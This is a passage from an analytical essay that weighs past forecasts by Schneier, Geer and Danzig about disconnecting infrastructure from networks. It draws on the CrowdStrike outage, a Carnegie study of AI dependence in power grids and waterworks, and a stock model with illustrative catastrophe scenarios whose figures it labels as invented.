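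| Schneier, 2017: policy will drive a backlash | Loosely | Governments mostly set conditions on connections and seldom banned them |
| Schneier, 2023: AI systems will start to be linked to sensors and actuators in 2024 | Yes, though "start" is a low bar | Right in direction; the main standard for linking AI models to outside tools appeared that November |
| Geer, 2018: the world will never again be as analogue | Yes, sector by sector | Right for meters, wrong for American voting |

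The premise that attacks would get worse has held up. Attackers have since disrupted water systems in several American states within days, and researchers have linked ransomware to deaths in hospitals. Galvin (2026), in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, reports a warning from the US National Academies that the most advanced AI is rapidly expanding what attackers and defenders can do. It proposes better security practices, better software, faster response and more intelligence sharing.

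That list helps explain why worse attacks haven't led to disconnection. Fear of attack also increases demand for protected connections, and a secure gateway usually costs an operator less than a crew. Schneier's third premise is another reason to doubt his conclusion. If owners don't pay for the harm their devices do, they will keep connecting them until a government stops them. Most governments have chosen to regulate the connections instead.

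Schneier's forecast is more accurate if read loosely. Lithuania's limits on Chinese manufacturers and CISA's advice to remove unneeded remote access are conscious decisions about what to connect, but they came without a peak in connectivity. He also wanted connected devices to keep some minimal function when disconnected, which resembles the isolation capability that American and allied agencies recommended in 2026.

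The exceptions to Geer's forecast support his reasoning, because they needed public money or laws. American states went back to paper ballots, and Sweden required some shops to accept cash.

### What the three said later

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Raghavan and Schneier (2024) count nearly 7,000 cancelled flights and describe disruption at hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. They blame market pressure, which leads companies to outsource more and more software and hides the resulting dependencies.

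In *It Is Time to Act*, Geer (2024) wrote that there was "nothing new to be said" about the outage. In a later interview with The Cipher Brief, *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, he still wanted mechanisms that don't fail together. He proposed stress tests like those banks faced after 2008. A company might have to show that it could operate if a third of network capacity disappeared and staff had to reinstall half of all desktop computers by hand.

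However, Geer had come to favour fast recovery more. In 2018 he worried that instant repair would require automation with nobody in control. In the interview he argued that if nobody knows whether software flaws are rare or everywhere, the prudent aim is to cut repair time towards zero.

Danzig later urged the Defense Department to adopt AI quickly, because whoever first uses it to find and fix flaws gains a large but temporary advantage (ChinaTalk, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025). This is compatible with his earlier advice, since a power company could check its software with AI and still keep an analogue gauge.

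### Why connection is hard to reverse

Competition and labour costs push operators to connect their equipment. Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory told The CyberWire that operators digitise industrial equipment mainly for economic reasons, citing a process that once needed 100 people and now needs a handful. A company that keeps all 100 has higher costs than its rivals. A public waterworks has no rivals, but its council still has to justify what it spends on wages.

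*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, adds that dependence makes the process hard to undo. It argues that AI is becoming essential to running American power grids, transport and communications, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to manage the risks. As AI displaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. AI also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power and water. The study compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting to the internet and acquired security problems they still have.

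They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly", but they aren't asking for disconnection. They think the current AI boom can bear the cost of making systems more resilient.

The invented example of the town's reserve crew shows how the cost of going back could rise even if the pumps don't change. The crew was cheap because the town could borrow workers from parks and roads. If automation has eliminated those workers' jobs, the town has to employ a dedicated crew, at more than 80 times the cost.

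This part of the argument is plausible, but it depends on how quickly workers leave. According to the study, AI is "expected to gradually displace human labor", and a gradual loss would give operators some warning. Operators could also keep a few skilled people and drill them, as Geer wanted. One could test the claim by asking utilities that adopt AI control in the late 2020s to run without it for a week every few years.

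Carnegie researchers have some record of useful warnings. In January 2024 they wrote that a technical or human error could set off a cascading outage, though they gave no date or probability. CrowdStrike's update set one off six months later. In Just Security's *Our lives depend on cloud*, they call the danger "painfully obvious" and claim no special foresight.

### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will limit how quickly it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they think the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads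 into safety-critical work decades after its invention.

This suggests that AI will be slow to reach the controls of a large power grid. New American grid security rules can take almost seven years to go from recommendation to enforcement, and standards for running important control systems in the cloud are still drafts. Even a very capable model released in 2027 might have little effect on those systems before the 2030s.

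The same slowness protects existing connections, because an order to disconnect would also need drafting, consultation, money and staff, and operators would have years to object. Slow institutions therefore favour installed equipment, which in most sectors is increasingly connected.

Kapoor and colleagues' view and the Carnegie warning may each be right about different organisations, although the two seem hard to reconcile. A transmission company can't move its main control system to a new AI supplier without satisfying its regulator. A small American waterworks faces few binding security rules and could sign up for an AI service in an afternoon, if it had the money and its equipment allowed it. The waterworks can therefore adopt AI before safeguards are in place, while the transmission company is still waiting for a standard.

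Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. That puts them closer to Danzig and Geer than their optimism about AI might suggest, although infrastructure can be made resilient without reducing the share that software can reach.

### Forecasts with numbers

Most numerical forecasts of connected equipment, such as those for smart meters and factory robots, show growth. They can be wrong, as Umbelino's warning about exposed industrial devices was.

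Schneier and Geer attach no probabilities to their predictions. To be scored, a forecast of disconnection would need a population, a threshold and a date. For example, it could give the probability that at least a quarter of the American water systems that could command a pump remotely on 1 January 2027 will have permanently lost that ability by 1 January 2032.

That threshold is close to the stock model's break-even rate of 5.2% a year, at which owners would disconnect about 23% of the original systems in five years. But someone would have to count the connected systems before anyone could apply the threshold.

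Forecasts of isolation mandates are easier to score because laws have dates and texts, but the question has to specify whether a duty to be *able* to disconnect counts. If it does, the American pipeline directives already qualify.

### How one catastrophe could break the trend

The trends in meters and controllers come from years in which no cyberattack on infrastructure killed thousands of people. Extrapolating from them assumes that the next decade will be similar. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary whom Geer quotes, expected otherwise: "There will be a cybersecurity Three-Mile Island." Work wanted plans made in advance so that the accident wouldn't halt technological development.

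A catastrophe could change several rates in the stock model at once. After one, a government could order existing equipment offline, forbid network links in new equipment and stop upgrades to old sites. Insurers could add to the pressure by refusing to cover cyber war, because operators who had to bear those losses themselves would have more reason to disconnect. In the Cipher Brief interview, Geer quotes the reinsurer Munich Re as saying it would rather leave the cyber insurance business than cover cyber war.

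The next figures are invented. The software-reachable share starts at 50%, changes according to the model's original connection rates, and reaches about 62% after five years, when the catastrophe happens.

| What happens after the catastrophe | Share after ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | about 70% |
| Owners permanently disconnect a fifth of connected equipment, then old habits return | about 61% |
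| No mass disconnection, but only 30% of replacements get links and upgrades stop | about 56% |
| Both | about 46% |

A single wave of disconnection sets the trend back by about five years. Lasting rules on new equipment reduce the software-reachable share more by the end of the decade, without disconnecting anything. Headlines after a disaster would probably focus on the disconnections.

If the chance of such a catastrophe is 2% a year, or about 18% over the decade, and it leads to both responses, the most likely reachable share is still 70%, but the average over all outcomes is about 66%. Extrapolation predicts the most likely outcome correctly but leaves out the catastrophe. Geer's point that extreme events dominate the average applies much better to the damage from attacks, which has no obvious ceiling, than to the reachable share, which can't fall below zero.

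Past shocks have had very different effects. Nuclear power, Schneier's own model, kept growing in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident. Its share of electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to about 19% in 1990, because utilities finished plants they had already started. New orders had stopped before the accident. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan cut nuclear power from about a quarter of its electricity in 2010 to none in 2014. The first reactors restarted in 2015.

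Japan could go that far because it had other power stations and could import fuel for them. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted more places than most cyberattacks, but airlines had no comparable substitute for their computers, and the immediate remedy was to repair them. Singapore's hospitals had a partial substitute, because staff who lost internet access could still use the internal network.

If waterworks were disconnected, crews would have to run them by hand. A government could order every waterworks offline within a week of a catastrophe, and most could probably comply for a day or two. Many would then run short of staff, so the government would have to send help, exempt the smallest systems or let them reconnect.
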